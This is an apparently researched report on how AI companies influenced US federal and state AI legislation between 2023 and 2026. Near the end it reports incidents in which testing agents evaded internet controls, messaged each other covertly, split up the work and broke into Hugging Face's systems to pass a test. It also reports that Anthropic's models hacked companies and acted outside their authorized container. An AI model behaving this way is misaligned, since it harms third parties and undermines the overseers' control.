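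Businesses did not cite their own work more than others did, which was unexpected because researchers had found that pattern in public health. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses and nine universities, made 55% of all self-citations. The paper's discussion states that businesses most often refer to their own research, but its figures contradict this. Businesses' own work made up 16% of the research they cited, compared with 40% for universities. Of the businesses' citations to their own research, 64% were to *preprints*, papers not yet peer reviewed. Preprints were also common overall, at 42% of all research citations.

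These results cover businesses in general, so they do not show whether OpenAI or Google cites less than a university. The number of citations is also a crude measure of quality. Tran and colleagues call civil society organizations "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options before a decision, because these organizations cite many kinds of sources. But an advocacy group can cite fifty sources that all support the same conclusion. The researchers acknowledge they did not record which policies a comment supported or how it used each source.

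### Whether comments are a channel of capture

Wei and colleagues define *regulatory capture* as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. It can happen through *information capture*, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply.

Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the idea that companies can overload regulators with information through public comments alone, because businesses supplied neither more citations nor more research than other organizations. Only one of the 17 interviewees raised information overload, and gave the example of companies' comments to NIST on its guidance for managing AI risks. The agreement between these two different methods suggests that flooding regulators with documents was not the industry's main strategy.

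Companies can also gain an advantage by holding information back. Experts in nine interviews mentioned what Wei and colleagues call information management, usually withholding important facts about models or training data. Tran and colleagues found that businesses sent short comments with few citations, which is evidence against capture by overload but consistent with capture by secrecy. To detect secrecy, a researcher would have to compare what a company told the regulator with what its staff knew at the time.

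The experts considered other channels more important. Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academia in 10. Still, most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They worried more about weak or absent regulation than about strict rules that keep out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition.

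These numbers reflect the beliefs of a small group of experts and don't measure how often each tactic worked. The researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts, excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI, and showed interviewees a list of possible tactics, which may have prompted some answers. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a larger study of industry influence that identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and compared the methods to those of the tobacco and oil industries. Its researchers used news articles, so they could find only what journalists had reported.

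Leach's study of the Senate hearings offers some evidence of agenda-setting. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' success serves American values. In her best example, Altman said OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer. At a later hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

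Her evidence on inevitability is weaker. She quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Booker, who used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so the senator cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. She also writes that Altman was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI or limit companies' power, although he proposed a licensing agency at the same hearing, the kind of specific request that a search for broad themes can easily miss.

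The dominance of industry witnesses is also less clear than Leach's count suggests. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, only eight of whom are affiliated solely with the technology industry. Industry witnesses are a majority only if they include critics such as Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a professor who had signed the open letter calling for a pause.

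It is also hard to tell whether officials act on what they read. *DOCKET* (2026), which covers 42.3 million comments on federal rules of all kinds, found that agencies adopted commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of the provisions they rewrote. But Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments involved no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often cite comments mainly to protect a rule in court. Officials had even more freedom in the Action Plan consultation, since they did not have to respond to any of the comments.

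The similarity between the Action Plan and the private sector's requests is only modest evidence of influence, because the administration had already committed itself to American leadership and to sparing businesses unnecessary burdens (Tech Brew, 2025). Companies may have persuaded the administration, or they may have tailored their requests to its existing positions.

AI could create a new bias in how officials hear the public. *DOCKET* found that language models, when asked how a rule should change, mostly made arguments typical of government and industry commenters. They rarely made those of unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to adopt a different persona. The study tested how models write comments, not how they summarize them, but its findings are a reason to check a model's summary against the original comments before relying on it.

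### What word counts and themes miss

Tech Brew counted 22 uses of the word "freedom" in OpenAI's 15-page submission. The count suggests OpenAI thought the word would appeal to the administration, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI meant freedom of speech or freedom from state regulation, or believed what it wrote.

Grouping submissions by theme can also hide disagreements. In their Action Plan submissions, Anthropic wanted stronger export controls, including on some model weights, while Meta opposed controls on open weights. Just Security nevertheless listed export controls among the subjects on which the submissions converged. A topic model could put both companies' requests in the same category because they use much the same words.

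The largest gap is private lobbying. Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They also cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. US lobbyists must disclose their clients and the issues they work on, but not what they say in meetings, so even a complete set of disclosures would not show whether a company asked for the same things in private as in its published proposals.

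## How far laws and bills follow company proposals

Anthropic published its transparency framework on July 7, 2025. Less than three months later, California enacted SB 53, which contains many of the same duties. The public record only partly supports the idea that a company wrote the rules. State legislators mostly turned existing company practice into law, and they dropped several stricter provisions because of industry opposition. The duties that went beyond company practice came largely from other sources.

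### What would count as influence

A company proposal probably influenced a law if it meets four conditions:

1. The company made it before legislators wrote the matching text.
2. The two match in details that could easily have differed, such as a deadline or a list of exceptions.
3. Legislators or official records credit the company.
4. No earlier source explains the match better.

Politicians choose whom to thank, so their crediting a company is imperfect evidence that its proposal shaped a law. It is also hard to rule out earlier sources, because by 2025 companies, academics and legislators had been exchanging the same ideas for two years. Comparing the law with the possible sources on points where those sources disagreed can help show which one it followed.

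These conditions detect only additions to a law. Companies can also influence a law by persuading legislators to delete provisions, and the evidence for that is in the differences between drafts.

### SB 53 and the California expert report

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published its final report on June 17, 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, added the disclosure duties to SB 53 on July 9. Until then, the bill had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

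Anthropic published its framework two days before the bill's new text appeared, which left too little time to write the bill around it. Anthropic could have influenced Wiener privately, or through its October 2024 paper, which proposed similar disclosures. But Wiener could also have drawn on the draft report that the experts released in March.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final vote, lists three advocacy groups and no companies as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Wiener's office said that the bill drew on the experts' recommendations, and the Secure AI Project matched the bill's main provisions to passages in the experts' report.

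Wiener and the advocacy groups had good reason to emphasize the report because they needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned it. The points on which the experts and Anthropic differed are therefore better evidence of whose proposals the bill followed.

| Subject | Anthropic, July 2025 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | Cover only large companies | Avoid thresholds that depend on the developer's size | Heavier duties only for large companies |
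| Safety incidents | No reporting duty | Developers must report, users may | Developers must report, the public may |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who expose false claims of compliance | Consider protecting reports of risks that break no law | Protects reports of violations and of catastrophic dangers |
| Models used only inside the company | No specific duty | Oversight should include internal testing and safety controls | Regular confidential summaries of risk assessments to the state |
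| Outside evaluators | Not required | Emphasized independent evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them |

SB 53 follows the experts' recommendations on incidents, whistleblowers and internal models. It is closer to Anthropic's proposals on company size and outside evaluators, but neither similarity is strong evidence of Anthropic's influence. Exempting small companies is popular with legislators whoever suggests it, although an earlier version of the bill used the $100 million revenue figure that Anthropic had given as an example. The bill also required independent audits until legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents.

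SB 53 also leaves out two provisions Anthropic wanted: a named officer responsible for compliance and 30 days to correct violations. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while Anthropic's framework did not cover cyberattacks.

### What opponents removed from SB 53

Legislators cut a good deal from the bill before its final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes and gives the reason plainly: "To address opposition concerns". Among other things, legislators:

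- dropped the independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left out many of the outsiders who test or audit models
- let developers keep risk assessments of internal models out of public view
- exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

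This is the best evidence of industry influence on any of the three state laws, because an official analysis connects the changes to the opposition. But the opponents on record were trade associations, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. The analysis does not show which companies wanted which cuts. Anthropic endorsed the narrower bill in September.

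The legislature refused some of the opponents' requests, including one from three of the associations for at least 60 days to correct violations. These associations also wanted the law to cover small developers of dangerous models, citing DeepSeek. The experts had made the same argument, but covering small developers would also have put the associations' smaller rivals under the same rules as their members.

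OpenAI may be responsible for one clause, which lets California accept a federal rule on incident reports that is at least as strict as its own. The timing fits Lehane's August 2025 letter to Newsom, but the clause gives OpenAI much less than he asked for, and the Assembly analysis does not attribute it to the company. Legislators could easily have thought of it themselves, since many people expected Congress to act eventually.

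### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Anthropic published its framework, so the framework cannot have shaped that version of the bill. That version was much stricter than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

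Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but insisted on changes. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. California had also borrowed from New York. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted that SB 53 mirrored the bill then waiting for Hochul's signature.

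New York's legislators first passed a bill that forbade risky releases, but the final act dropped that ban. A year after the bill first passed, Anthropic requested a similar power to block releases.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. He said Congress had not passed a similar law because many of its members were captive to special interests, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed SB 315 before it passed the legislature in May, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

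SB 315 has the closest link to a particular company because it took over the contents of SB 3261, which Anthropic had supported, though that support does not show that Anthropic wrote the bill. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the law as modeled on those of California and New York. The law's main addition is an annual independent audit, which Anthropic's 2025 framework did not include.

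| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | Anthropic's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Same as California | Closely follows California | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | No reporting duty |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No |
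| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Removed before the final version | Yes, with stronger internal channels | Yes, but narrower |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | No amount given |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except audits and some other duties | Not applicable |

The Illinois reporting deadline comes from the state senators' summary of the signed law. CSIS, whose analysis ended in June, listed 15 days.

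California and Illinois also bar cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models, and Illinois extends this to AI regulation generally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These bans create a single standard within each state, as companies wanted Congress to do nationally. California's ban was another change that legislators made in response to opponents.

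### Why the modest bills passed

CSIS compared six state bills with three other sets of rules and found that modest measures close to industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

One explanation is that companies had an effective veto, but CSIS puts more weight on what it calls coevolution, in which the same people worked on several sets of rules at once. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on Europe's Code of Practice. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the code and the California expert report. A handful of companies commented on nearly every set of rules. CSIS also suspects a lock-in effect, in which SB 53 became a convenient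 benchmark for other states once it had passed despite opposition.

Coevolution helps explain why the laws are similar, but it explains less well why the surviving ones are mild. Existing company practice matters more there. Companies were already doing much of what the laws required, so they had little reason to fight those requirements. In support of SB 53, the Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", and Anthropic's letter of support also said that the bill would formalize existing practice.

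The companies influenced the state laws more through practices they had adopted a year or two earlier than through their blueprints. Governments had partly prompted those practices by pressing the companies for safety commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

Illinois's audit requirement is an exception to the pattern CSIS found, because it goes beyond what most companies were already doing. It became law after OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill, which fits the theory that companies have a veto. But Claude Mythos Preview had also made the risks more obvious by then, and legislators might have approved audits without the endorsements. A few state bills are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

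### Who followed whom in reverse federalism

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint asked Congress to require published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits. State legislators had already put all of these into bills. In July, OpenAI's Lehane credited California with creating the disclosure framework, New York with showing that a second state could adopt it, and Illinois with adding independent verification.

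Audit requirements are the clearest example of companies following legislators. SB 1047 contained one in 2024. Legislators then put audits into SB 53 and an early version of RAISE, but removed them from both when industry objected. Illinois's legislature approved an audit requirement in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal version in June, after industry groups had spent much of the previous two years resisting the idea.

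OpenAI's Lehane urged states to keep future laws to the elements that the three laws share and warned against "policy creep" and "mission creep". He did not want states to conduct highly technical reviews or manage national security risks. A state that took this advice would pass nothing much stricter than Illinois's law, so reverse federalism both encourages and limits state legislation.

It will be hard to tell whether other states are following OpenAI's advice. Massachusetts was considering a bill very similar to SB 53 in June 2026, but it had chosen that model before Lehane wrote his post. Newsom had also called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If more states copy California, the governor and the advocacy groups behind the bill will have at least as good a claim to the credit as OpenAI.

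### The Great American AI Act

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but its members had produced several serious proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the first major bipartisan one, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, on June 4. That was two days after OpenAI published its blueprint and six days before Anthropic published its own. Roll Call described the draft as long expected, so neither blueprint can have shaped much of it, although the companies may have lobbied its sponsors earlier.

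Most of the draft's safety duties came from state laws. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and still let state attorneys general enforce the standards. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks covering the same subjects as California's, including internal use and the security of model weights. Penalties would reach up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

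CSIS noted that the draft also includes independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI developers, and that Virginia and Connecticut had recently put this idea into law.

The draft would give companies a limited form of the preemption they had wanted since at least March 2025. It would displace state laws that specifically regulate model development, but not laws on how people use models. The preemption would end after three years, whereas OpenAI had not suggested an end date.

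The draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. This is quite similar to an earlier request from AI Progress, the AI companies' coalition, which asked in 2025 for a ban on forced disclosure of datasets. But the request may not explain the provision, because AB 2013 regulates the development of models and any broad preemption clause would probably have displaced it.

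Lehane called the draft a productive step and said many of its provisions were worthy of support. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the existing minimum in state law into a federal maximum. That criticism applies to model development, where states could not add stricter duties for three years even if the risks grew quickly.

### From preemption to the power to block

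By September, Senate negotiators were considering much stronger rules. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing a bill with a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in court. Stan (2026) described the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, based on Reuters reporting, and noted that the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests.

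This was close to a compromise between the two leading blueprints. It would have combined the preemption of state law that OpenAI proposed with the blocking power, subject to judicial review, that Anthropic proposed. The effort appears to have stalled. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and their bill was not among the three serious proposals that Hashim and colleagues counted on December 4.

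| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main power over developers | Who tests | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Independent verification organizations | Displaced for three years on model development |
| Senate negotiations | Apparently stalled, no text | Block unsafe models, subject to court challenge | In dispute | Displaced |
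| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised in November, no Republican sponsor | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Independent verification organizations | Stricter laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced | Approve advanced models before release | Independent verification organizations | Stricter laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Bipartisan discussion draft | Block releases, limit the pace of development | Government evaluators inside the companies | Stricter laws survive |

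FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE all give the government a power that OpenAI had opposed in June, and none contains the preemption the company wanted in return. Obernolte had helped lead the original version of FRONTIER but had not formally joined the revised one. Trahan's position had changed in six months, from a draft that would displace state laws to a bill that leaves stricter ones in place.

The three bills are closer to Anthropic's framework, which also proposed a way to block dangerous models. But Anthropic preferred a narrow power that depended on listed violations, and it was willing to accept some preemption in exchange for a strict federal law. MONITOR's licensing scheme goes well beyond what Anthropic proposed.

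SAFE is the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked Congress to require. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as hacking another company. OpenAI had asked only that developers notify the victim of such an attack. Anthropic wanted Congress to leave existing liability rules unchanged.

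SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. OpenAI had also asked for limits on development, in September and on November 30. The September statement came early enough to be a source for the bill but contained no mechanism for legislators to copy. The November statement came too late, in the same week as the bill.

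Parts of the SAFE and MONITOR bills resemble what OpenAI requested in 2023 more than what it requested in 2026. In May 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested limiting the annual growth of frontier capabilities, and Altman told senators that he would create a licensing agency. The bills contain versions of both ideas. These may not have come from OpenAI, because many researchers and advocacy groups had since proposed licensing and limits on the pace of AI, and they continued to do so after OpenAI stopped.

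None of these bills was close to passing. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when unfinished bills expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Even if SAFE passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

### The White House accord

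The administration chose voluntary rules while Congress debated binding ones. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

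External audits were already in both companies' June proposals and in the Illinois law, so the idea could have come from any of them. The accord applies sooner than the Illinois law but is weaker in most other respects. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it, and Amodei said at the signing that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was still under discussion.

The accord originally set no deadlines. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee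 meeting.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The commitments set no date for the auditor to finish, and none of the announced deadlines requires a company to publish the results. Illinois law requires audits starting January 1, 2028.

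## Why companies changed what they asked for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft asked for lighter rules in 2025 than in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for much stricter ones.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | License the most capable models | Displace state safety rules; keep federal tests voluntary | Require tests and audits but let the developer decide on release; agree on shared limits to development |
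| Anthropic | Fund better tests; register large training runs; require outside testing | Require published safety plans and test results | Require independent evaluation; give government some way to block a release |
| Google | Rely on existing regulators; assess high-risk uses | Displace state laws on frontier models | Create an industry-funded regulatory body under federal oversight |
| Microsoft | License models and data centers | Speed up energy and data-center projects; release government data | Avoid early restrictions on open models |

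Meta hardly moved. In both March 2025 and July 2026 it wanted government to leave open models alone.

There are three plausible explanations for the changes, and each implies a different pattern of requests. If companies were responding to new evidence about AI, they should have asked for stricter rules after a model or an accident revealed a danger, whoever was in power, and those rules should have addressed that danger. If they were responding to political openings, their requests should have followed elections and pending bills. If they were protecting their business, each should have asked for rules that burdened it less than its rivals or that prevented something worse.

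### New evidence about AI

In June 2026, Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview to help explain why Anthropic now wanted regulation to go beyond transparency. This explanation is more believable because Anthropic had already told the White House in March 2025 that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

OpenAI gave a similar reason in September, when Lehane attributed its change of mind on some of the four California bills to "the recent jump in capabilities". This makes sense for the bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, since a better model could help someone design a pathogen. It makes less sense for the bill on children's use of companion chatbots, though Lehane did not specify which bills he meant. OpenAI also risked little by endorsing the bills, since Governor Newsom had signed two of the four the day before, according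 to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The most alarming evidence of the summer came from OpenAI's own agents, as the company recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, without many of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Some agents refused to take part, but others left messages for one another, divided up the work, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. Nobody had told any of them to attack another company. Most already had the right answers but wrongly believed they needed more to get credit.

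OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier warnings. One OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize what this meant.

The July break-in probably prompted the duties that Lehane added in September, to monitor models for misaligned behavior and to notify any organizations the models had hacked. These duties closely match what went wrong in the break-in, although Lehane's statement never mentions Hugging Face. The break-in cannot explain OpenAI's June blueprint, which came out more than a month earlier.

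But a company trying to repair its reputation might have made the same requests at the same time. On July 31, watchdog groups had called on Congress to investigate the incident, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

New evidence does not explain the earlier change well. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, yet OpenAI and Anthropic asked for less regulation. Developers also learned in those years that models like GPT-4 were not catastrophic. That would justify raising the threshold for a license, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped asking for licensing altogether.

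### The political opening

Politics better explains why companies asked for less regulation in 2025. OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint in January 2025, the month President Trump returned to office, and the new administration wanted light regulation. Anthropic also asked for less, and Amodei said this was because little more seemed possible. However, OpenAI's position began to change before the election. The company was already emphasizing free-market competition in March 2024, and it opposed California's SB 1047 that August.

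State laws then changed what companies could expect if Congress did nothing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ten-year freeze on such laws, as Amodei noted in a statement defending Anthropic's opposition to it. California and New York adopted their laws that year, and by May 2026 Illinois legislators had approved yearly audits. Each new state law reduced the work a federal law would add and made preemption more valuable. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that it would have preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

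The events of June 2026 came too close together for their dates to show much about why the companies changed their requests. President Trump signed his executive order on voluntary testing on June 2, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *AI* (2026), and OpenAI published its blueprint the same day. The House draft and Anthropic's framework followed within eight days. OpenAI cannot have written its blueprint in response to an order signed that day, though it may have known the order was coming. Both companies also asked for more than the president had offered, which a company that simply followed politics would have had little reason to do.

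Amodei wrote that policymakers had become "unusually open" to action, partly because the risks were now visible and partly because of a public backlash against unregulated AI. If he is right, companies and politicians changed their minds because of the same evidence, and the two explanations would be difficult to separate.

September is a better test, because much of Washington was hostile to regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor. OpenAI still asked for mandatory rules, though it had a lot to gain from staying on good terms with the administration.

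Legislation had better prospects in the Senate. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported that Senator Klobuchar said on July 30 that she and Majority Leader Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess. Lehane declared the policy window open on September 9, just as that recess was ending, so his timing fits the Senate's calendar about as well as it fits the break-in.

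### What the requests would cost their authors

Stanciuc observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. If so, the rules it requests should burden it less than they burden its rivals.

| Request | Cost to the author | Cost to rivals | Does self-interest explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's licenses, 2023 | Little at first, since existing models were exempt | Highest for a newcomer that catches up | Fairly well |
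| OpenAI's preemption and voluntary tests, 2025 | None | None; other large developers gain too | Yes, but it gives OpenAI little advantage |
| Anthropic's disclosure law, 2025 | Little, since it already published most of this | Higher for large companies that published less | Fairly well |
| OpenAI's tests and audits, June 2026 | Some delay and expense | Similar for Google and Anthropic | Partly, because preemption would save money |
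| Anthropic's blocking power, June 2026 | Possibly a lost or delayed release | Similar for OpenAI; higher for developers of open models | Poorly |

The thresholds in Anthropic's framework cover Anthropic itself, and its Mythos models had caused the alarm, so it might well have been the first company that a regulator blocked. Axios nonetheless expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance when it published the framework. Two days after publication, the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and Anthropic still supported a blocking power with a fair process.

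Self-interest could explain why Anthropic kept that position. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the government's order. A statute with clear limits and court review would give Anthropic more protection than it had in June. But Anthropic had proposed the statute before the order, so the order cannot be why it first did so.

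Reuters noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it made the proposal. A commentary from Fudan University suggests that Amodei's essay presented the company's head start on compliance to investors. That may have been part of the motive, but investors would also worry about a government that could block Anthropic's main product. More generally, almost any request that would burden a company might also improve its reputation, so if reputation counts as self-interest, hardly any request could be evidence against a self-interested motive.

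Companies might also have a commercial reason to ask for regulation, which is to keep skilled researchers who are hard to replace. In July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the US government to help build ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Lau and colleagues. If keeping researchers was a motive, the evidence would still matter, because it is what worried them.

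Commercial interest best explains why companies drew different but reasonable lessons from the same event. After the break-in, OpenAI wanted monitoring and notification. Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs open models, launched an alliance with Microsoft and others to promote open security tools. According to Lau and colleagues, the alliance pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to contain the attack.

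### Different reactions to the Senate talks

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about the bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the frontier laboratories were already commenting on the unpublished text. On September 14, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

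Anthropic's objections had already put an earlier agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, summarizing a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", apparently a standing power to have models halted. Anthropic had already suggested limits on such a power in its June framework, so the second objection was not a reversal, though it looks self-serving because the department had just cut off two of Anthropic's models.

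On September 16, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Anthropic's position was closer to the letter's than OpenAI's was, although Anthropic would accept some preemption of state laws.

Lehane argued that OpenAI "cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good". A company might well accept a weak bill because it had become convinced of the danger and wanted something passed quickly, or because it wanted a mild law in place before Congress could write a harsher one. Gold reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, and that Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency, certification of new models and criminal penalties.

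OpenAI's support for part of another bill counts somewhat against the more cynical interpretation. On September 15, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed such a federal mandate. OpenAI's June blueprint had already proposed one, so only its support for the text of a particular bill was new. The concession was modest, because OpenAI supported only parts of the bill and Illinois was going to require audits anyway.

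By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). AI executives visited the White House the same day, and Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

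On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI's capabilities may outgrow people's, and Amodei proposed principles for a new law. Democrats had by then won control of the next Congress, so asking for stricter rules made political sense again. The proposals therefore don't show that anything besides politics shaped the companies' requests.

### Records and conduct that would separate the explanations

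Senate staff probably already have some of the most useful records, the laboratories' comments on the unpublished bill. Comparing these with the blueprints would show whether the companies asked for the same things in private. Lobbying disclosures are less helpful. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, a record for both, but the totals don't show what the companies asked for.

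Dated drafts of OpenAI's June blueprint would show when the company first included mandatory testing. If that was soon after a worrying test result, the evidence was probably the cause. If it was when Illinois was about to approve audits, politics would be more likely. The best sign of a commercial motive would be an internal estimate of what each clause would cost OpenAI and its rivals, especially if OpenAI then dropped the clauses that would have hurt it most.

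The companies could also volunteer more information. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Representative Casar (2026) asked for the logs and the number of times in the past year that an internal Anthropic model had acted outside its authorized container. In September he complained that Anthropic had provided neither. There may be good security reasons to withhold the logs, but a count would be of little use to an attacker, and Anthropic was asking Congress to make developers disclose more about their risks.

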